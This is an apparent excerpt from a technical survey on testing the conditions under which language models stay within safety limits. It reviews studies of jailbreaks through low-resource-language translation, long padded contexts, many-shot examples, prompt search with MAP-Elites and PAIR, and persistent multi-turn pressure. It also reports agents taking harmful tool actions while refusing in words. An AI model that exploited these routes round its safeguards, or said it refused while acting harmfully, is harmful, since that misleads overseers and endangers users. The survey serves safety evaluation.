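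The results partly support sparsity. Reality denial had the strongest and most consistent effect of the four pressures, and in the three smaller Qwen models its effect on deference barely depended on the system prompt. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the fitted coefficients imply that reality denial raised the log-odds of deference by about 1.3 when the system prompt prioritized truth and lowered them by about 0.9 when it prioritized satisfaction. The average effect in this model was 0.2 and not statistically significant, so a screening test that kept only significant average effects would have discarded this pressure.

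Gringras's scaffold study contains a similar case. Across all the models tested for sycophancy, the scaffold that splits up questions changed measured safety by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, which was not significant. This average combined the large loss for Claude Opus 4.6 with the large gain for Llama 4. Testing each model separately would have revealed both changes.

Conditions can interact even when only one model is tested. In the persona experiments described earlier, the same persona affected the same model very differently depending on the attack. Park and colleagues found that in 18 of 21 model-attack pairings, at least one persona made the attack more successful than it was under the default setting.

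These studies show that two-way interactions can be too large to leave out, but they provide much less evidence about interactions among three or more deployment settings. An and colleagues' regression includes interactions between the system prompt and each pressure. It omits interactions between two pressures and all higher-order interactions, although the study's design would have allowed both.

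A tester can reduce the risk by working in stages. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a planning guide, recommends screening experiments followed by tests that build on the results. Telford reports that some practitioners spend only a quarter of their resources on the first experiment. For language models, the later stages should include some randomly chosen combinations of conditions that were not used to fit the statistical model, because a three-way interaction may show up only in those.

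### Spending trials near the limit

Results from the first stage can also determine where the next trials go. A condition with an estimated violation rate of 20% is almost certainly outside a 1% limit, so measuring it more precisely won't change the map. Level-set estimation concentrates trials on conditions that could still fall on either side of the limit.

In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) developed methods that use yes/no outcomes to estimate where an unknown function is at or below a threshold. They applied these methods to the study of human perception, where researchers look for the faintest stimulus a person can detect. If the function is a model's violation rate, the methods estimate which conditions have true rates within the limit.

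The procedure starts by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that assumes similar conditions have similar rates, and it gives an estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for every condition, tested or not. A rule then selects the next condition, the tester runs a trial there, and the cycle repeats. One early rule, called the straddle, selects the condition with the highest value of

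−|*μ* − *γ*| + 1.96*σ*

where *γ* is the threshold. The first term favors conditions close to the limit, and the second favors uncertain ones. On the log-odds scale, a limit of 1% is −4.6. A condition with an estimated rate of 0.8% and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about 0.8. One with an estimated rate of 20% and the same standard deviation scores −2.2, so the next trial goes to the first.

The straddle rule tends to choose too many points at the edges of the tested range, where uncertainty is high but a trial gives little information about other conditions. Letham and colleagues' look-ahead rules calculate how each possible result would change the classification of other conditions. In their experiments, rules that accounted for the whole map were more reliable than those that accounted for only the point under test.

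Level-set estimation is somewhat difficult to apply to language models. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that the usual Gaussian process methods apply when the function is continuous. Context length has a natural scale, and a model may behave similarly at nearby lengths, although its behavior could still jump at some length. Languages have no such scale, so the tester must decide which ones count as similar.

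Conditions near the limit also take the most trials to classify. If the true violation rate is 0.8%, a tester needs about 14,000 independent trials for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, fewer than 500 are enough. It may be more efficient to leave a borderline condition outside the envelope and use the trials on other conditions.

Adaptive testing also gives a condition more chances to pass by luck. A condition with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one 299-trial test, but if the tester repeats the test ten times and keeps the best result, the chance is about 40%. A fresh set of trials, with its size fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

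### Searching for failures

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures instead of the single worst one. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a version called MAP-Elites on three language models. They divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed.

The search began with 100 prompts. At each step, the program picked a stored prompt, changed it and sent the new version to the model. Two judge models scored the response for harm from 0 to 1. The program then assigned the new prompt to a cell in the grid and kept it if the cell was empty or if its response scored higher than that of the prompt already there. After 15,000 steps, each filled cell held the prompt whose response had scored highest.

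| Model | Cells filled | Share of grid (coverage) | Cells with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.04% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.32% | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.32% | 0 |

Coverage is the share of grid cells in which the search placed a prompt, so it isn't a violation rate. GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage, but its highest score was exactly 0.50 under every search method tried. This may be partly because the scoring formula gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their confidence.

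Random search with the same budget filled 5.28% of the grid for Llama-3-8B. PAIR, an existing attack method in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, filled 61.44%, almost as much as MAP-Elites. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many cells with scores above 0.5. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a search has found most of the failures.

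An empty cell does not mean that the model is safe there. In shorter tests of five other models, coverage for Mistral Large 3 averaged 27.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. To map an envelope, a tester could replace the two axes with language and context length. This would produce a useful list of places to investigate, but not violation rates.

### From tested rates to rates in use

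The rates found by search are too high to describe ordinary use because the search selects prompts that produce harmful results. In Munshi and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells had a score above 0.5. The search tried about 38 prompts per filled cell and kept the worst. If every cell got 38 independent prompts, each with a 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, about 86% of the cells would still score above 0.5.

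Prompts chosen because they caused misbehavior may not even predict whether a problem will become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting changes between OpenAI models. For types of prohibited content whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, prompts that had previously caused misbehavior predicted the direction of change 54% of the time. Giving the new model a representative sample of past conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

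Testers can deliberately oversample risky conditions and still estimate the rate in use if they reweight the results. Suppose a tester runs 500 ordinary requests in English and 500 in Hindi with tools, and finds violation rates of 1% and 20%. The raw average is 10.5%. If the deployment is 90% English and 10% Hindi with tools, the rate in use is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

Testers can reweight the same results for a customer with a different mix of use, as long as the rate within each condition stays the same.

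The same method works for individual records. If reviewers select a conversation with probability *q*, they give it a weight of 1/*q*, so one with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 conversations. *PinSieve* (2026) uses such weights for a content-review system in which people check only some of the items that the software passes. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. Prompts from an adaptive search can't get weights this way, because nobody knows how likely ordinary users are to send them.

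Reweighting also requires enough data in every important condition. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a study of errors in language model procedures, points out that dividing results into groups leaves fewer observations to estimate each group's rate. If a condition accounts for 30% of use but has only ten trials, all without failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, so it could add up to 7.8 percentage points to the overall rate. A condition with no trials has no measured rate, so if 5% of use falls in untested conditions, they could add up to five points.

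## Language

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little online text for a model to learn from, and raised GPT-4's rate of harmful compliance from under 1% to 79%. In their review of earlier work, Bonás and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues found ChatGPT responded unsafely to 0.63% of harmful requests in English and 28.25% in Bengali.

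Studies from 2026 show a less uniform pattern. Some strong models have almost no safety gap between languages, a few small models have very large gaps, and several models are less safe in English than in any other language tested.

### Harmful actions in five languages

The request for a hiring filter that shows only men comes from Lumen-bench, a set of 108 workplace scenarios on which Bonás and colleagues tested 30 models. In another scenario, a user wants to delete documents before a court can ask for them. The researchers wrote the scenarios in Portuguese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. Each scenario has six versions, five of which add a sentence of social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department has already approved. The researchers ran every version under two system prompts, in 194,400 trials total. The "ethical" prompt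 told the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests, and the "neutral" one did not.

Replacing the ethical prompt with the neutral one raised the share of trials with a harmful action from 2.76% to 13.64%. Differences between languages were smaller on average. The table shows them under the ethical prompt.

| Language | Average harmful-action rate | Models worse than in English | Models better | Models tied |
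|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | | | |
| Portuguese | 2.0% | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| Spanish | 2.0% | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Mandarin | 3.0% | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 14 | 4 | 12 |

Mandarin has the second-highest average rate, although the models that did better in Mandarin than in English slightly outnumber those that did worse. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B raise the Mandarin average. Without them, it is 0.2 percentage points below the English average. They also account for about half of the average increase in Hindi. The six most expensive models averaged 0.05% in English and 0.03% in Hindi.

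The researchers tested whether a typical model does worse in another language than in English by comparing each model with itself on the same scenarios. They used a test that ranks the differences by size, so one extreme model can't dominate, and corrected for making four comparisons under each system prompt. Under the ethical prompt, harmful actions were significantly more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. Under the neutral prompt, they were significantly more common in Hindi and Spanish, but the Hindi result was no longer significant when the analysis included only the 102 scenarios with complete data. The languages in which models do worse therefore depend partly on the system prompt. Social pressure seems to matter less for this comparison. None of the 40 interactions between a type of pressure and a language was significant after correction, although 30 models may be too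 few to detect small ones.

The paired test found no Mandarin effect for typical models, but that result can be badly wrong for a particular model. Under the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took a harmful action in at least a third of its Mandarin trials. In 218 of the trials with a harmful action, it also refused or objected in words.

Across the whole benchmark, 8.57% of the 16,822 trials with a substantive tool call combined a harmful call with a refusal or objection. The share ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin. When the researchers replayed these calls in a simulated company, 69% of them changed its records or settings. The exact shares are uncertain because a person checked the judge's labels on only 83 Portuguese responses, and agreed with 14 of the 21 the judge had put in this category. Nobody checked the Hindi or Mandarin labels. The main language differences are more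 certain, because the same four comparisons are significant when the researchers ignore the judge and count every call that could change something. However, this count includes harmless calls, such as reports to a compliance office.

The researchers wrote the scenarios in Portuguese, so poor translation can't explain the Portuguese result. But the English version is a translation, and if it states the harm more plainly than the original, the model will look safer in English than it is.

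Matched harmless tasks help explain why some models had no violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its harmless trials and took no harmful action on the paired requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 also took no harmful action, but it completed only 61 of the harmless trials, so its lack of violations may be partly due to a general tendency to avoid using the tools.

### A joint test by government institutes

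Members of an international network of government bodies that test AI found smaller gaps. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, and human raters decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

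The raters accepted an average of 85.1% of responses from one model and 73.7% from the other, which the report does not identify by name. Every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. A small gap between languages doesn't make a model safe, since raters still rejected about a quarter of the second model's responses, although this figure includes irrelevant answers and responses to jailbreaks.

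The gaps varied by type of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, with acceptance near 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The institutes also compared a model judge with the human raters. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The Japanese figure is larger than the gap between English and any other language, so scoring by the judge alone could have changed which languages looked safest. The judge's most common error was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Correcting for such errors requires human labels in each language.

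Human ratings have problems too. Vij and colleagues note that raters sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Most languages had few raters, and the results come from a single run per language.

### African languages and unclear answers

Two studies of African languages report much larger gaps. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

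These figures are weak evidence about language. The English requests were direct, while the others presented the same intent as folklore, history or a request involving a traditional ruler, so the effects of language and framing can't be separated. The scoring program looked for English phrases such as "cannot assist" and could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The sample is also small. Igala's 35% is about 5 refusals in 14, which is compatible with a true rate from 13% to 65%. The study suggests that these languages need proper testing, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap or how the four languages rank.

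*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) avoided some of these problems by pairing 100 harmful English requests with translations that a native speaker verified. The study sorted the responses of four small open models into refusals, harmful compliance and unclear output, such as incoherent text or text in the wrong language.

| Model | Refused in English | Complied in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
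|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusals fell sharply in all four models, but harmful compliance rose in only two. Harmful compliance fell from 17 to 4 in Aya, whose developer does not list Somali among its supported languages. Dahir read the 30 Somali responses labeled as compliance and found only nine coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

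The models did little better on harmless requests. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of 50 harmless Somali prompts, and the other three models did so for 2% or fewer. Most of the drop in those three models' refusals therefore reflects an inability to use Somali.

### Why a model stops refusing

When a harmful request is in another language, a model may fail to recognize the harm, recognize it but not refuse, or not understand the request at all. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to distinguish between the first two explanations.

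The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Amharic and Khmer. They rarely refused harmless prompts in either group. The researchers recorded activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new prompt's position along it is its harmfulness score. Other experiments in the study confirmed that changing the activations along this direction changes how often the models refuse.

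The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model usually failed to refuse, so the models contained information about harm that did not lead to refusal.

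However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range where the model normally refuses. A lower score could reasonably count as weaker recognition, which makes the two explanations harder to separate than the paper's title suggests. The harmful and harmless prompts may also differ in subject and style, in which case telling them apart doesn't require understanding harm.

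Models may also have failed to refuse some prompts because they didn't understand them. Aziz and colleagues labeled responses only as refusals or non-refusals, so their non-refusals may include unclear output. Their three models are versions of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the Somali study, where most non-refusals were unclear output. A model can detect that a prompt is harmful and still be unable to write a coherent reply.

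### The language of the request and the language of the page

A single interaction can involve several languages, as when a user asks in Hindi about a web page in English and wants the answer in Swahili. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help with the harm. A model could refuse before opening the page or after reading it. The researchers call the decision to open the page tool admission.

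With the page kept in English, translating the request from English into six other languages raised the average rate at which models opened the page from 46.9% to 67.4%, and the rate rose in all ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21.3% of requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo. A general increase in tool calls doesn't explain the rise, because four commercial models opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, while their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%. Translation quality explained only part of the increase, since the average rise across the ten models was still 23.3 points, down from 27.5, when only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check were counted.

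Opening a page does no harm by itself, and a model can still refuse afterwards. But in the commercial models, the share of requests that led to both an opened page and a harmful answer also rose, from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

Translating only the page had no consistent effect on harm, perhaps because the models still answered mostly in English. Requiring an answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers in the commercial models from 50.3% to 57.4%, among requests for which the model opened the page under both instructions. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi, but 1.4 points in Igbo and Swahili, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

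Four smaller open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers in four lower-resource languages than in English, but they also understood fewer requests and did not refuse more often. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% of responses in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages, while refusals stayed near 25% and unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. When asked to summarize each request's goal in English, the models succeeded on 99.2% of the English requests but on between 10.0% and 48.4% in the lower-resource languages. A model sorted responses into refusals and failures without a human check, so those shares are rough, but the separate comprehension test is consistent with them.

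### Separating the parts of a language gap

Item response theory, introduced earlier, can also split up the effect of language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the log-odds of a safe response are

*a* · [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*b* + *γ* + *τ*)]

As before, *θ* is the model's general safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is the prompt's discrimination. The new terms, *γ*, *δ* and *τ*, are zero in English. For other languages, *γ* is the difficulty added for every prompt and model, *δ* is the change in one model's safety, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of one prompt.

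The data alone can't fully separate a language's overall difficulty (*γ*) from its effect on individual prompts (*τ*), because a language that is harder overall looks the same as one in which each prompt happens to be harder. The study therefore uses 40 prompts that behave similarly in all languages as a common reference, and assumes that most values of *τ* are close to zero.

The study collected 1.9 million responses to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. It tested 16 commercial models at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok models responded unsafely to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An automated check found that Grok failed to understand the prompt in only 2.2% of its responses, so incomprehension doesn't explain the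 difference. On a second benchmark, English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. The study doesn't identify the cause. Prompts originally written in English may work best in English, though the study describes this explanation as unlikely.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but it had a large effect on the badly translated prompts. Their average *τ* was 0.582, compared with 0.125 for well-translated prompts. At the average discrimination of 2.72, that difference multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by about 3.5. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, so some of the apparent failures may not be real.

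A correct translation can also change what a request means to its reader. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of *τ* and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In some, the wording sounded less threatening than in English. In the joint government test, there was a legal mismatch. Translators had written the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the raters applied Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a request to infringe its copyright was harmless by that standard.

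### Why the gaps differ so much in size

Four of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing their results removes most of the variation between models.

| Study | What it counted | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonás and colleagues | Harmful tool actions, ethical prompt | 1.2% | 40.2% in Hindi |
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful prompts not refused | 16.5% (average of ten high-resource languages) | 67.5% (average of six low-resource languages) |
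| Dahir | Harmful prompts not refused | 0% | 93% in Somali |
| Dahir | Harmful answers | 0% | 12% in Somali |
| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful answers after opening a page | 63.3% | 70.9% in Igbo, 60.9% in Lao |

The measured gap ranges from 93 points to slightly below zero. The two Somali rows use the same responses, so the difference between 93% and 12% comes entirely from how the study counted unclear output. In the last row, the high English rate leaves less room for an increase, and the test also gave the model a page that assisted with the harm. Other models would widen the range, since the most expensive ones in Lumen-bench had almost no violations in any language.

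### Language as a condition in the envelope

Results for a language reflect several factors at once, including its script, the amount of training text in that language, and the quality of the translated prompts. Hindi is the only language in Lumen-bench written in its script, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the script from that of Hindi itself. The amount of training text doesn't predict safety well enough to replace testing. English was the least safe language for at least one model, and requiring answers in Igbo had a smaller effect than requiring them in Chinese.

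A tester should record the languages of the request, the retrieved text, the answer and the system prompt separately. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and tool descriptions to match the request, four commercial models opened the page for a further 5.8 to 12.1% of harmful requests. An envelope measured with English instructions may therefore not hold once a deployer translates them. The test should also include prompts written by native speakers, because most users' prompts aren't translated from English.

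Statistical models can help decide what to test in a new language. The item response model in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* predicted safe and unsafe results in a language it had not been fitted on with an AUC of 0.875, while predictions based on past rates by language did no better than chance. The model could therefore pick out the prompts most likely to produce unsafe results. But AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Halving every predicted violation rate would not change it, so it can't show that the violation rate in a language stays within a 1% limit.

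Bounding a model's violation rate in a language requires trials in that language. After 30 independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is still 9.5%, however many clean trials the tester has run in other languages.

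## Context length and long conversations

A long context usually differs from a short one in several ways at once. It contains more tokens, which may be novels, log files or the model's own earlier replies. The request may come before or after them, and they may have arrived over many turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). Each of these differences can change the violation rate, so if a tester measures the rate at a few lengths and fits a curve to length alone, the curve may not apply to a deployment with a different kind of long context.

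### Separating length from everything else

To measure the effect of token count, a tester adds more text of the same kind, in the same place, within a single message. Replacing the text with different text of equal length shows the effect of content, and moving the same text from before the request to after it shows the effect of position. To measure the effect of the number of turns, the tester splits the same text across more messages, for example by sending 20,000 tokens in twenty messages instead of one.

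Adding turns without controlling the amount of text mixes the effect of more turns with the effect of more text. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) puts the same final yes/no question at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 of a conversation, but the versions with more turns also contain more text.

Tests of long conversations need a separate control for the model's earlier replies, because a model may keep answering the way it did before. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces those replies with neutral text of the same word count. Any change in the final answer then comes from the content of the replies, not their length. The experiment used ordinary tasks, but the design would also work for harmful requests.

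The way software stores the conversation history can also affect safety behavior. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), compressing the context with an encoder network substantially weakened refusals of harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless ones stayed near zero. Two products with the same model and the same 100,000-token history may therefore need separate tests if they store it differently.

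Testers also have to decide when a conversation ends. Among the 7,525 conversations in *PsychoPass* (2026), failed attacks always used all eight permitted turns, while successful ones typically ended after 3.3 turns. Comparing these conversations by length would make long ones look safer, but only because attacks stopped once they had worked. Continuing every conversation for the same number of turns avoids this error.

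### Agents with padded contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied the amount, type and position of extra text given to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, whose public test set has 44 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. They chose the easiest wording of each task, which names the first tool and lists the steps, so that difficulty would not limit performance.

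The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers placed it before or after the task. A judge model labeled refusals, and a rubric measured how much of each task the agent completed. The table shows the results for random padding after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
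|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000 tokens | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, then reached zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

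The 10% for Grok comes from the paper's abstract. In the results section, the rate at 200,000 tokens is given as half the original, which would be about 40%, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Grok accepts up to 2 million tokens and GPT-4.1-nano up to 1 million, but both performed poorly far below those limits.

GPT-4.1-nano was losing the ability to do the tasks even as its rising refusals made it look safer. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. Judging by the harmless tasks, lost competence alone would halve the original score, and the rise in refusals would cut the remainder by 37%, leaving about 32%, close to what the researchers observed. By this rough calculation, lost competence accounts for more of the drop than refusals do.

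Some of the refusals may reflect lost competence, since a model that loses track of its task may reply that it can't help, and a judge could label that a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance continued to fall.

Grok, by contrast, refused less often, but its scores on harmful tasks also fell because it could no longer complete much of anything. Someone who measured only refusals would conclude that GPT-4.1-nano became safer with length and Grok more dangerous, although both completed less of the harmful work. Neither result justifies including 200,000 tokens in an envelope, because a low violation rate that comes from incompetence may not last.

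The type and position of the padding also changed the results. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction as padding, followed by related articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok's performance fell faster when the padding came after the task, perhaps because it separated the instructions from the work. In a small share of refusals, the agent had already called at least one tool, and this share grew with context length, especially for Grok.

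None of the padding resembled the code and tool output that fill a working agent's context. Filters run by the companies that provide access to the models may also have caused some of the refusals.

### Harm that the model has to infer

Most safety tests state the harmful aim outright. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, either stated in the input or recognizable only by combining information scattered through it. They counted a response as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the aim, so partial help counted as safe. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

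| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim inferred | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Length made little difference on average when the aim was explicit, with one large exception. Gemini 3 Flash gave safe responses to all 100 explicit requests without added text, but to only 72 at 16,000 tokens and 55 at 64,000. The other 14 models never fell below 89% safe responses.

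When models had to infer the aim, most of the gap was already present in short inputs. Added text widened it, but nearly all of the further decline came by 16,000 tokens. Difficulty finding the information doesn't seem to explain the gap. GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, correctly inferred harmless aims from similarly scattered information in 95% to 100% of cases, even at 64,000 tokens. At that length, 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe.

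Higher reasoning effort helped, especially with long inputs. At low effort, the larger model, GPT-oss-120b, responded safely to inferred aims 72% of the time without added text and 12% of the time at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, the rate fell from 92% to 63%. An envelope measured at high effort may therefore not hold if a deployer reduces effort to save money.

A long context can also contain examples for the model to imitate. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that a model's resistance to giving a harmful answer, measured by the negative log-likelihood of that answer, fell as a power law in the number of harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that further training could make the decline less steep, whereas earlier work had found that training changed only the starting level.

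### Safeguards over many turns

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during ordinary conversations, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that they "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave a model up to 20 messages from a conversation, scored its next reply, and then repeated the test with more of the earlier messages included. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and 41.1% with 350 of them.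 The second figure includes only conversations that had 350 earlier messages, so part of the rise may reflect differences between the conversations. Other models, mostly GPT-4o, wrote many of the earlier replies, and the conversations might have developed differently with GPT-5.4.

To separate the length of the history from the behavior it contained, the researchers fitted the equation

*y* = *α* + *β* · (*N* / 100) + *γ* · (*s* / 0.1) + error

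*y* is 1 if the reply shows a given behavior and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of added messages, and *s* is the share of earlier replies that already showed the behavior. For a fixed *s*, each 100 added messages lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 percentage points and raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4. They did not detectably change the rate of actively facilitating harm. But *s* measures only one feature of the history, so *β* may still include effects of the conversation's content, such as the user's growing distress or a drift in the model's persona.

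A model can therefore become less safe by failing to help, even if it gives no harmful advice. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulated conversations with children, where responses got worse mainly because models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. A policy that forbids only harmful content would count neither failure as a violation.

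A model's own earlier replies may sustain harmful behavior. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of delusional chats, found that the chatbot's consistency with its own messages was the dominant influence. The paper recommends testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, which a test that stops at the first violation can't measure.

Safety can decline much further when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models, each talking to a copy of itself that played a user persistently pursuing one of two harmful goals. Across the six combinations of model and goal, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful over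 time, but the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the accumulated history mattered. Salmani and Lewis stress that they did not isolate the effect of the number of turns. The study included thousands of conversations but only two goals, so it provides little evidence about other requests.

Some models become more careful as a conversation continues. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who gradually developed psychotic beliefs. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the beliefs as a possible clinical problem within six messages, Claude Opus 4.1 did so abruptly at message 21, and four models never did. The later messages were also more alarming, so the script can't show whether the added caution came from length or content.

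OpenAI has since reported progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates for these improvements, so the 50% could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

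Agents that work for hours have a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training to improve this kept the model aligned for longer.

Even if length has no effect on individual replies, a longer conversation provides more chances for a violation. If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 50 replies is 22%. An envelope should therefore specify whether its limit applies to each reply or to each conversation.

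### Fitting a curve to length

Adding 1,000 tokens to a 1,000-token input doubles it, but adding them to a 100,000-token input barely changes it. For this reason, the logarithm of length is usually a better starting point than length itself. In the mixed-effects model, this gives

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + (*β* + *b*ₘ) · log₂(*N* / 1,000) + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₘ

where *N* is now the total number of tokens, including the request. The coefficient *β* is the average change in log-odds each time the length doubles. As before, *b*ₘ is the model's random slope, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ₘ are the random effects for the prompt and the model.

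Context length, like language, can affect models in opposite directions. For inferred aims in the study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b's average rate of unsafe responses rose from 9% without added text to 60% at 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next's fell from 56% to 40%. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 15% to 29% at 16,000 tokens and then fell to 22%, so a straight line fits it poorly.

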